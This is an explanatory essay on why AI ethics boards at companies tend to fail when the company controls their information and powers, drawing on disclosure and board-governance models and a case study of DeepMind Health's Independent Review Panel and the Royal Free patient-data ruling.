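# Why ethics boards at AI companies tend to fail when the company controls what they see and can ignore what they say

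## What is an AI ethics board, and what powers can a company give it?

An AI ethics board is a group that a company sets up to judge whether its work on artificial intelligence is ethical or safe. Companies also call these groups panels, councils or committees. Their members may be employees or outside experts. Most boards are advisory, meaning the company may lawfully ignore their opinions. A few make binding decisions, which a contract, charter or law obliges the company to follow.

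Interest in ethics boards grew as technology companies published principles for responsible AI from 2016 onwards, but the boards remained uncommon for some years. In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, de Laat (2021) searched the web for evidence of how 24 companies that had publicly committed to AI principles were putting them into practice. Fourteen had reported no concrete step to govern AI internally, and two had only made their teams more diverse. The other eight had an ethics body at the top of the company. SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind (Google's London laboratory) had both an internal committee and a group of outside advisers, while Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Facebook had only internal bodies. The search could find only what companies chose to publish, so the count may miss some arrangements.

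Several of the best-known boards ended badly. Google closed an external council before it had met. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the eleven board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, *How to design an AI ethics board*, 2023). One explanation is that the company controls what the board sees and can ignore what it says. Whether this explanation is right depends partly on what powers each board had.

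### How an ethics board differs from other overseers

An internal ethics team is made up of employees whose regular job is ethics work, such as training engineers or checking products. An ethics board meets to give a judgement. The two can be hard to tell apart. Microsoft's AETHER committee is an ethics board in this sense, because it brings together specialists, engineering leaders and nominees from the company's divisions to make recommendations on AI across the company. Microsoft's separate Office of Responsible AI is closer to a team, because it convenes the groups that check products against the company's principles.

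A governing board, by contrast, consists of the directors who legally control an organisation and can dismiss its chief executive. A committee of directors has some of that authority. In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an oversight committee of directors that could stop the release of a model over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fits neither category well. It can appoint a majority of the company's directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* The trust also has an advisory role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes company policy that entitles the trust to receive reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, and to be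 consulted on policy changes. Under that policy, the chief executive and a senior safety officer decide whether to deploy a model, then tell the directors and the trust before going ahead. The trust has no vote on individual releases, and its main power is appointing directors.

Outside auditors examine a company and report what they find, but they do not run it. Regulators get their powers from law. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses bank supervision to show how much these roles differ. A bank does not pay its supervisor directly at its own discretion. The supervisor can escalate through known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. A typical company ethics board has none of these protections.

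### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Each choice includes options that leave the company in control.

A company can ask its ethics board to advise the directors, interpret ethics principles, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. The company keeps the most control when it limits the board to general advice, because managers can welcome a warning about strategy and still make every release decision themselves. If the board's remit covers particular releases, the board is involved while the company can still stop them.

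An internal board leaves more control with the company than an external one. Senior managers can disband an internal board, and its members risk their careers if they press for unpopular measures. An external board is a separate legal entity, and its contract with the company can oblige the company to follow its decisions. However, insiders already have some information and understand how the company works, whereas outsiders depend on public material and whatever the company shares. A contract could reduce this disadvantage by giving an external board its own right to documents and interviews.

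If executives choose an ethics board's members, renew their terms and can remove them at will, they can shape the board's direction over time. Schuett and colleagues favour letting the board choose later members. They would allow removal only for a special reason, with a special majority, and never for the substance of a decision. Members who meet only a few times a year also have little opportunity to study a complicated product closely. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, and the company paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended.

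A company can choose how its ethics board makes decisions and what legal force those decisions have. A very high voting threshold can prevent the board from reaching any decision, and a board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency. The company keeps the most control if the board is purely advisory. A contract can make the board's decisions binding, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach. The contract may also include an override clause, such as one that lets the directors reject a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one company ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and those powers concerned content moderation.

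Resources include money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays the board directly can use the next payment as leverage. A company can also withhold or delay information, or put an important fact deep in a long document, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. A board with its own funds can at least commission an audit or hire a specialist firm to check part of what the company tells it.

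### The levers a company can hold

These choices determine who appoints the board's members, sets its budget and agenda, controls its access to documents and staff, decides whether it may publish, and can overrule or abolish it. The table compares a weak design with a strong one, though few real boards would match either column in every row.

| Lever | Who holds it in a weak design | Who holds it in a strong design |
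|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The company, at will | The board chooses new members; removal requires cause |
| Budget | The company, year by year | A trust holds money that the company cannot take back |
| Agenda | The company picks questions and calls meetings | The board picks cases and can call urgent meetings |
| Access to documents and staff | The company decides what to share | The board can demand documents and interview employees |
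| Permission to publish | The company | The board, with a duty on the company to reply |
| Override | The company, without giving reasons | Nobody within the agreed remit, or the directors under strict published conditions |
| Abolition | The company, at any time | The company only with the consent of independent trustees |

Much of the right-hand column resembles the advice in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who both sit on Meta's Oversight Board. They ask for irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, published reasons, and a public company response to both binding decisions and recommendations. Their minimum list does not include a right to internal documents or staff, so a board could have everything on the list and still know only what the company had told it.

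A company can undercut a power it gives the board by limiting the board in another way. If it cannot dismiss a member, it may be able to wait for the term to expire. If it must obey the board's decisions, it may still limit which cases reach the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a stop authority that exists on paper but has triggers so narrow that it never applies. Yoshino and Lemos note that directors appointed by Anthropic's trust hold a majority on the company's board, but that the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms and shareholders retain powers to override it.

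A board with the powers in the strong column, which picks its own members and is hard to close, may be accountable to nobody. Schuett and colleagues accept that a powerful ethics board would need oversight of its own. They also expect many companies to refuse to set up such a board because it would reduce the company's power.

### Why companies create ethics boards

Company directors often work part-time and depend on managers for information, so an independent ethics board with technical, legal and ethical knowledge can help them ask better questions. The ethics board may also notice a likely misuse before release, while the company can still change the product, and it can hear from an engineer whose manager wants to release the product despite a safety flaw.

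Companies also create boards to win public trust, especially after a scandal. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, traces the creation of Meta's board to a period when the public did not trust Facebook to protect users' rights, yet the company alone decided what billions of people could post. They co-chair that board and have an interest in its reputation, but their account of its origins is unflattering to Meta.

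The hope of avoiding regulation is harder to document, since companies have little reason to admit it, but there is some evidence that the tactic can work. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental rules, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry took part. If the result carries over to AI, one company's ethics board would do little to hold off a law, while similar boards at every leading company might do more. In the formal model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves on administration but also leads to delays.

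### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses ethical commitments or bodies to improve its image or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation", an easy option for companies and governments unable or unwilling to regulate properly. He described a member of DeepMind's ethics team who stressed at a conference how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

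Wagner did not reject ethics as such. He proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

- early and regular participation by all relevant outsiders
- a mechanism for independent external oversight
- transparent procedures that show why decisions were taken
- a stable set of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
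- a clear account of how the commitments relate to existing law, including what happens when they conflict

An internal committee does not meet the second criterion on its own, however sincere its members are. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, shares the concern about ethics being used as a tool of deregulation but warns against trivialising ethics and moral philosophy.

The evidence does not support applying the charge to every company. De Laat concluded that it did not fit Google, Microsoft or IBM, which had built and released software for detecting bias and explaining the outputs of AI models. He also found about ten companies that publicly supported government regulation. These findings are weak evidence about boards, because useful software does not show that an ethics body ever changed a decision, and a statement in favour of regulation is easy to make. In interviews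 for *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) also found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics.

Defenders of voluntary bodies reply that law alone is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He still wants government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Yoshino and Lemos also think legislation is necessary, but they expect that companies will usually have moved on to new technology by the time legislators respond. A board can meet within days. It may also see more than a regulator, because it can work with employees and unfinished products.

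The argument about speed is persuasive, although a board gains nothing from meeting quickly if managers can ignore its conclusions. The argument about seeing more holds for a board with real access to documents and staff, but under a weak design the company decides how much access to give.

### What would count as failure

An ethics board can fail by missing serious problems, perhaps because the company withheld information or because members lacked the time or skill to understand what they had. Missing a problem that nobody could reasonably have found should not count as a failure.

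A board can also identify a problem without affecting the decision. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which concerns military and abusive uses of AI, argues that existing ethics processes produce thorough knowledge of risks but carry no formal authority to block a use. Advice may still work without that authority if managers respect it or fear public criticism. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging this by how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more revealing than the number of outright stops.

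The last kind of failure is a company closing a board because it has become inconvenient. Closure alone does not prove this, because the board may have finished its task or the company may have replaced it with a stronger one. The timing and the stated reasons also matter.

By these definitions of failure, the claim is that an ethics board will usually fail when the company controls its information and can ignore its judgement, and that boards with independent access to information and binding powers will fail less often. The claim would be weaker if boards without such access or powers regularly caught serious problems and changed decisions, or if boards with strong powers failed about as often. It would also be weaker if the best-known failures were mainly caused by something else, such as a poor choice of members or a staff revolt.

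It is hard to reliably compare boards that have strong powers with boards that have weak ones. Resignations and closures attract attention, while advice that a company follows may leave no public record, so the known cases probably overstate how often boards fail. Companies that grant strong powers may also have been more careful to begin with.

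## Why is a board's approval worth little when the company chooses what it sees?

A board's approval is informative only if the board would probably have refused it if something had been wrong. A company that chooses what the board sees can often get approval for good and bad work alike, even when the members are honest and competent. Economists have studied versions of this problem for decades, mostly involving salespeople, managers and company directors. Their models lead to different conclusions, and one well-known argument implies that the problem should correct itself.

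### Ten projects, of which the board sees four

Suppose a company has ten projects. There is a 50% chance that exactly two of them have serious flaws and a 50% chance that none do. An ethics board has time to examine four, and it would recognise a flaw in any project it examined. It finds no flaws in the four it examines.

If a board reviews four of a company's ten projects and finds no flaws, what it should conclude depends on who picked the four. If the board picked them at random and two of the ten projects are flawed, the chance of missing both is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7, or 1/3. Suppose 600 companies are reviewed this way, and half have two flawed projects while the rest have none. About 100 of the 300 companies with flawed projects would get a clean report, as would all 300 without. Since 100 of the 400 companies with clean reports would have flawed projects, a clean report lowers the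 probability of flaws from 50% to 25%.

If each of the 600 companies knows where its flaws are and shows its board four sound projects, all of them get a clean report. Half of them have flaws, so after a clean report the probability that a company has flaws is still 50%. The board has learned that those four projects are sound, but nothing about whether the company has flawed ones.

Showing the board more projects helps surprisingly little while the company does the picking:

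| Projects examined | Probability of flaws after a clean report, if the board draws at random | The same, if the company picks to hide flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 8 | 2% | 50% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

If a company has ten projects and two are flawed, it can show its board as many as eight without including a flawed one. A single project drawn at random would tell the board more than those eight, because it has a one-in-five chance of being flawed.

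A clean report is weaker evidence even if the board only suspects that the company is hiding something. If the company is equally likely to have picked what to show at random or to hide flaws, a clean report lowers the probability of flaws only to 40%. A company that does not know where its flaws are cannot hide them on purpose, but it may hide them by accident, for example by presenting the projects with the best documentation.

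Outsiders may end up worse informed than the board. Someone who reads that independent experts examined four projects and found nothing may assume the projects were chosen at random and put the probability of flaws at 25%, when it is actually 50%. The review has then made the public more confident without making any project safer.

The board can sometimes learn from a hand-picked sample, however. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only a few of them. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst piece reported. Similarly, if the company's four best projects look mediocre, the board can infer that the other six are no better. The company in the example avoids showing mediocre projects because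 it has eight sound ones to choose from.

### Formal and real authority

A veto alone does not solve the problem. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that these executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the company's divisions.

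Their model has a superior, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate, who looks for a project to recommend. The two could be a board of directors and its managers. Each puts some effort into investigating the possible projects and learns either everything about them or nothing. If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she accepts whatever the subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the recommended project will probably do her some good.

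If the superior learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the superior makes the real choice with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose a part-time board has a 20% chance of learning the facts about a question and the managers have a 90% chance. The board then makes the real choice 20% of the time and the managers 72%. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to propose anything. The board could overrule the managers every time, but it usually has no basis for doing so.

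How much the superior loses from this depends on how closely her interests match the subordinate's. Suppose her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and she can expect the subordinate's favourite to be worth α*B*, where α is between 0 and 1. Before subtracting anything for her own effort, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. With *B* at 100 and α at one half, the board in the example expects 56, compared with 100 if it always knew the facts.

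In the model, the superior also chooses how hard to investigate. She investigates more when more is at stake, when her interests diverge further from the subordinate's, and when the subordinate is less likely to know the answer. A board that trusts the managers will therefore check less, which is dangerous if the trust is misplaced. Overload and urgency weaken the superior's control further. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors, like outside examiners of a thesis, usually have to rubber-stamp a document if they get involved only when it reaches them. An ethics board that meets twice a year and receives its papers shortly beforehand is in much the same position.

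An advisory board is weaker than the superior in this model because it has no formal authority. In the model, someone without formal authority can still decide in practice if they know more than the person who has it. A board might manage this on a subject its members understand better than the managers do, such as how a medical product will affect patients. But the managers usually have both the knowledge and the right to decide when the subject is the contents of the company's own systems.

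Formal authority can sometimes force a subordinate to disclose information, as Aghion and Tirole show with a variation on their model. In this version, one of the possible projects would harm the superior, and the subordinate can prove which one. The superior can refuse every proposal until she sees evidence that it isn't the harmful project. An ethics board with a binding veto could similarly block a release until the company produced its test results, while an advisory board could only ask for them. The tactic works if the board can check the evidence and is willing to delay a launch, but neither is certain.

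### Why a tougher board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models when a chief executive would choose to share what he knows with the board. In the model, directors advise him on strategy, but they also monitor him and may overrule him. He has information about the company that they lack. If he shares it, they give him better advice but also monitor him more closely, and he risks losing control of the decision.

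The size of that risk depends on the directors. Independent directors are tougher monitors, so a chief executive has more to lose by being frank with them and may tell a very independent board little or nothing. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a less independent, "friendly" board, because the benefit of better-informed decisions may outweigh the harm from weaker monitoring (as summarised in Adams, 2009, *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*).

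Suppose good advice is worth 10 to the executive and losing a decision sets him back 40. He gains by telling the board the facts if doing so raises his chance of losing the decision by less than a quarter. He would therefore tell a board that would step in one extra time in five, but not one that would step in one extra time in two. A board that never stepped in would hear everything but prevent no bad decisions. Shareholders who want the most effective monitoring should choose the toughest board that the executive will still talk to.

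In a related result, Aghion and Tirole model a subordinate who may hold early information that would make it easier for his superior to investigate. If she can overrule him, he gains by sharing it only if he would do fairly well out of her favourite project. If their aims differ too much, he keeps quiet and hopes that she will have to accept his own proposal. If she cannot overrule him, he always benefits when she knows more.

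A purely advisory board cannot take decisions away from a company, so the company should have little to fear from being frank with it, though it may fear publicity if the board can publish damaging findings. The company also has to want the board's advice. In the friendly-boards model, a chief executive whose directors have no advisory role has no incentive to share anything that is not already public. A company that set up its ethics board mainly to improve its image is in a similar position, because frankness carries some risk and brings nothing the company values.

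The evidence for the friendly-boards idea is only suggestive. Adams surveyed all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of publicly traded companies in Sweden in 2005, and 628 replied. Directors who said the chief executive often asked them for advice also felt better informed and more active in discussions, while those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they participated less. This fits the idea, but chief executives may ask for advice from directors who are already well informed.

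On average, the directors agreed that they received enough information from management, but they could judge only the information they were given. A director might give the same answer whether or not managers had hidden a serious problem. These were also governing boards, so the figures may not apply to advisory panels.

### The argument that silence gives the company away

According to disclosure theory, a sensible board should not need a special right to information, because it can treat whatever the company leaves out as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of apples. The buyer knows that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, the buyer should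 conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty.

The same reasoning works from the top down. The seller with the fullest box gains by revealing the number. Once that seller has spoken, the buyer suspects that any silent seller's box is less than full, so the seller with the next fullest box gains by speaking too. This continues until only the seller of an empty box has no reason to speak. Milgrom proved more generally that the seller reveals everything that matters to the purchase in every equilibrium where the buyer takes account of each report and cannot commit to ignoring it.

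If the company could have shown all ten projects with no extra effort or expense, and the board had time to read them, a company without flaws would have shown them all. Showing only four therefore raises the probability of flaws to 100%. The earlier figure of 50% assumed that the board could not have examined more than four. A board that has time to read all ten should ask for the other six and treat a refusal as evidence of flaws.

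This serious objection holds only under conditions that ethics boards rarely meet. Where they are met, a right to documents would be much less important than it seemed in the comparison of weak and strong designs.

The most important condition is that the board must know what there is to disclose. Grossman's buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom notes that his result in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An ethics board may not know that a project exists, that engineers ran a particular test, or that an employee wrote a worried memo. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, attributed managers' silence to the same problem, since investors cannot be sure that a silent manager has any news to withhold.

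*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so the buyer cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Some information always stays hidden. Suppose that a product has an even chance of being unsafe, and the board thinks there is an even chance that the company ran a decisive test, which it would announce only if the result were good. Silence should then raise the board's estimate that the product is unsafe from 50% to 67%. If the board knew that the company had run a decisive test, the same silence would raise it to 100%. A list of the tests the company has run, even without the results, would therefore be quite valuable to a board.

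Companies can also keep information from a board by never collecting it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites earlier theoretical work in which sellers choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. A company whose ethics board is suspicious of it might put off a test for the same reason, and could then truthfully say it had no results.

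Grossman also assumes that disclosures are truthful and easy to make and verify. This is true of a diamond's weight but not of a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, since explaining the doctor's research to a patient might take four years of medical training. Much of the evidence about an AI system is closer to the doctor's research than to the diamond's weight. The company may also have innocent reasons for withholding information, such as patient confidentiality or a pending lawsuit, which makes it harder for the board to treat silence as a sign of guilt.

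Even where the theory's conditions hold, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. Jin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 324 participants, who played a game 45 times. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more for a higher guess, and the second earned more for an accurate one. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it.

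Players revealed a 4 or a 5 about 95% of the time, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet helped them because the guessers overestimated the numbers they did not see. Play reached the theoretical result only in a version where participants switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round. Showing participants general statistics late in a session about how often people disclosed each number was not enough.

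An ethics board gets very little of this kind of feedback. It may never find out what the company didn't show it, unless a journalist or former employee reveals it. Its members are experts and may be more sceptical than people playing a game for money, but they also have to work with the managers they would be suspecting.

Suspicion must also have consequences for the company. In these models, a suspicious buyer buys less or pays less, so the seller loses money by staying silent. A suspicious advisory board can refuse its approval, but the company may not mind very much. It will mind more if the board can publish its reasons, or if the company cannot release the product without the board's consent. The lack of binding power therefore makes the lack of information worse, because the board cannot penalize the company for staying silent.

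### What the models predict

If Aghion and Tirole are right, a board with strong legal powers but poor information will mostly approve what managers propose, and when it does resist, it will act late and on weak evidence. OpenAI's board is a good test because its directors could dismiss the chief executive, but some later complained of being kept uninformed. The model would look less useful if boards with strong powers but poor information regularly stopped bad decisions. It does allow for boards that refuse consent until they see proof.

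The ten-project example implies that when a company chooses what its board examines, regulators, reporters or staff will tend to find the serious problems, in work the board never saw. If such boards often found the serious problems themselves, it would mean that companies either choose less carefully than the example assumes or don't know where their flaws are.

The friendly-boards model and disclosure theory make opposite predictions about how a company responds to pressure from its board. In the friendly-boards model, a company becomes less open as its board becomes more independent or critical, and it is most open with a board whose advice it wants and whose interference it does not fear. The complaints about access at DeepMind Health, whose panel was free to criticise the company in public, are relevant to this prediction. In disclosure theory, a company becomes more open under pressure,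 because silence hurts the company when its board is sceptical. This should hold mainly for boards that know which documents and tests exist and can penalise a company for withholding them.

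## What did DeepMind Health's review panel achieve, and why was it closed?

DeepMind Health, a unit of DeepMind, built technology for hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). When it launched in February 2016, it announced an external ethics board, the Independent Review Panel. The panel persuaded the company to publish contracts, involve patients and improve a medical app. In June 2018 the panel asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of both DeepMind and Google, could undo DeepMind Health's promises. It got no clear answer. Five months later DeepMind announced that part of the unit would move to Google, and the panel closed.

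### A panel with unusual freedom

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose nine reviewers for their expertise and integrity. None had worked with him before. They included a professor of medicine, a venture capitalist and a former member of Parliament, Julian Huppert, whom the group elected as its chair.

DeepMind Health's reviewers set their own agenda and could hire any outside expert without the company's approval. They signed a simple pledge instead of non-disclosure agreements, so they could talk freely to the press. Their only obligation was to publish a report every year. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said it knew of no other company with a similar arrangement.

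The reviewers were unpaid at first, to show their independence. DeepMind Health gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and the company agreed to raise the budget. Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should do the same.

Unlike most company ethics boards, the panel controlled its own agenda and publications. DeepMind Health kept control of appointments and money, and could ignore the panel's advice or close it down.

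Accounts differ on when DeepMind recruited the reviewers. Suleyman and his colleague Dominic King said DeepMind had invited the reviewers long before any criticism from regulators or the press, but the Science Media Centre dated the request to June 2016, two months after the first critical press story. DeepMind may have announced the panel in February and filled it later. The order matters because a company that recruits reviewers after a scandal has a stronger motive to repair its image.

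### The Royal Free records

The hardest question in the panel's first year concerned Streams, a phone app that warned doctors and nurses when a patient might have acute kidney injury. The condition is sudden kidney damage that has few early symptoms and needs fast treatment. Streams displayed alerts from a standard NHS formula that checks blood tests for warning signs, and did not use AI.

In October and November 2015, the Royal Free, an NHS trust that manages a London hospital, gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test the app. The trust had signed the agreement with Google UK on 30 September, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, and DeepMind did not publicise the work.

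*New Scientist* reported on the arrangement in April 2016. In June the medical privacy group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and to the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data. The trust and DeepMind replaced the agreement with a more detailed one that November. In February 2017 the National Data Guardian said the copying had an "inappropriate legal basis", as medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017) recounts.

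The ICO ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that patients would not reasonably have expected the trust to use their information in this way. Digital Health lists the four legal principles the trust breached, which required it to process data fairly and lawfully, use no more data than necessary, respect patients' rights, and have proper controls, including an adequate contract with DeepMind.

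The contract did not do enough to ensure that DeepMind would process only "the minimal possible data", in the ICO's words, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Nobody had assessed the project's impact on privacy before it began.

The ICO did not fine the trust, and the trust could keep using Streams while it corrected the problems. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effect on privacy and commission an independent audit.

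The ruling was against the trust because Denham concluded that the Royal Free was the data controller and DeepMind the processor, as A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains. Under data protection law, a controller decides how and why to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions.

### What the regulator found and what the panel found

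The panel published its first report two days after the ruling. It had commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve, and DeepMind Health had let the firm read unredacted documents and ask for more. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, and he found no evidence that it had violated its contracts or breached confidence.

The panel and the ICO therefore agreed about who was legally responsible, but the panel left several of the ICO's other questions alone.

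| Question | ICO | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who was legally responsible for the data? | The Royal Free, as controller | The Royal Free, as controller |
| Did the tests have a proper legal basis? | No | No view; a matter for the Royal Free |
| Did patients know enough about the tests? | No | No view; it criticised DeepMind Health's wider public engagement |
| Did the first agreement limit the data properly? | No | The agreement lacked clarity, but the parties had since corrected it |

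medConfidential accused the reviewers of protecting DeepMind by choosing to "avoid looking at all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". Its coordinator, Phil Booth, said that the company was still receiving excessive amounts of data and that the panel had not thought this worth a mention.

Some of this criticism is unfair. The panel described the transfer, summarised its legal advice, and had expected the ICO to finish first. medConfidential also wrote that DeepMind itself remained in breach of the law, which went further than the ICO's ruling against the trust.

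Its main complaint is stronger. DeepMind could have acted lawfully as a processor and still been wrong to accept so many records without patients' knowledge. The panel argued that DeepMind Health should meet higher standards than other organisations because of its links to Google, but on this point the panel went no further than the legal position. It praised the company for later creating realistic data on imaginary patients for testing, but did not ask whether DeepMind could have used such data in 2015. medConfidential said that safe ways to test hospital software already existed.

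DeepMind's own apology was more critical than the panel's report. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017), DeepMind executives Suleyman and King admitted that the company had underestimated the rules around patient data. They also admitted that they had thought of their work as technology for clinicians, when it should have been accountable to patients and the public.

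A lack of information does not explain why the panel was so cautious. It had seen the contracts and the letters between DeepMind, the trust and the official bodies. It also seems not to have used all the access it had. In November 2016 the Royal Free London's *Key Q and A for the Media* promised that the reviewers could inspect the logs of every access to patient data, but neither of the panel's annual reports mentions an inspection of them. Outsiders had no such right. Powles and Hodson (2018), two critics of the project, wrote that DeepMind and the trust had rebuffed their requests to verify access through an audit.

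Despite their access, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data when they briefed the press on their first report, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*.

The panel had promised to return to the Royal Free case once the ICO finished. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) noted that the ICO's ruling matched the panel's own legal advice about DeepMind's role. It also welcomed the audit required by the ICO. The law firm Linklaters, which carried out the audit, found the trust's current use of Streams lawful but asked for improvements. The legal question was not quite settled. In August 2018 the Commissioner asked the National Data Guardian for her view of how the audit had treated confidentiality, adding that it "might be quite different" (ICO, *Common law duty of confidentiality*,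 2018).

### What DeepMind Health changed

The panel had more effect on the company's everyday practice. The table lists its main recommendations and what became of them.

| Year | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Publish all future public-sector contracts with few or no redactions | DeepMind Health published its agreements with further NHS trusts, with some redactions |
| 2017 | Respond positively to the ICO's findings | It admitted mistakes, helped the Royal Free meet the ICO's demands and hired an information governance specialist |
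| 2017 | Fix the security weaknesses | It fixed some and planned to fix others |
| 2017 | Consult medical colleges and experts on implementation early | It met several colleges and set up advisory groups |
| 2017 | Urgently develop a public engagement strategy | Engagement improved greatly, but there was no cohesive plan and the company still said little about its link to Google |
| 2017 | Consider the effects on performance management, litigation and staffing | Little changed; it replied that Streams was not designed for managing performance or planning staffing |
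| 2018 | Be open about the business model | It said it was still developing one |
| 2018 | Specify how it would work with the rest of Alphabet and what data could move | It restated the limits in its NHS contracts |
| 2018 | Find ways to make voluntary promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owner | It gave no direct answer |

The panel used its freedom to commission a security review. It invited three specialist companies to bid and chose First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks testing the app, its connections to other systems and the data centre. They found eleven weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published their reports. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would agree to a similar audit. It declined, saying it already knew its software was secure.

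A year later the panel was easier to satisfy. It said DeepMind Health had dealt with the weaknesses and didn't need another audit that year. But the company's own list showed that several fixes were still at the planning stage, including limits on repeated requests to most of its systems.

Advice on the design of Streams led to clearer changes. The panel hired Hu-Tech, a consultancy that studies how people use equipment, to examine the app. Hu-Tech recommended a warning for when a phone lost its signal, because a nurse who received no alerts might otherwise assume that no patient was in danger. It also questioned a button that offered only yes or no for whether the user would see a patient. By 2018 DeepMind Health had added the warning and replaced the button with three clearer options.

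The panel called public engagement the area of "most radical transformation". DeepMind Health had set up an online group of more than 50 patients and carers, held workshops and drawn up a set of values with people outside the company. The panel still wanted a three-to-five-year plan and a more diverse group of patients. It also objected that paying participants in shop vouchers put poorer people at a disadvantage.

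These results suggest that advisory boards can be useful, though some improvements might have happened anyway because DeepMind Health was also under pressure from the press and the ICO. Most of the successful recommendations also suited the company, since a safer app and better relations with patients would help it win over more hospitals. The panel also asked for limits on Alphabet's control, which was a much harder request.

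### New terms in 2018

The reviewers found that unpaid work was not sustainable, especially for members whose employers would not donate their time. They considered asking an outside foundation to pay them, which would have been more independent, but worried that people would ask why a charity should save DeepMind money. They preferred to be paid by DeepMind Health, which agreed to give each of them £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS. The total for nine reviewers was £55,413, more than the panel's original annual budget for all its work.

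The panel's second report also set out new rules on appointments. The chair and a representative of DeepMind Health would nominate each new reviewer, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. Reviewers would serve for one year at first and up to three years in total, with a possible extension. Three new reviewers had recently replaced three original members, and Huppert was about to step down as chair because of the panel's term limit.

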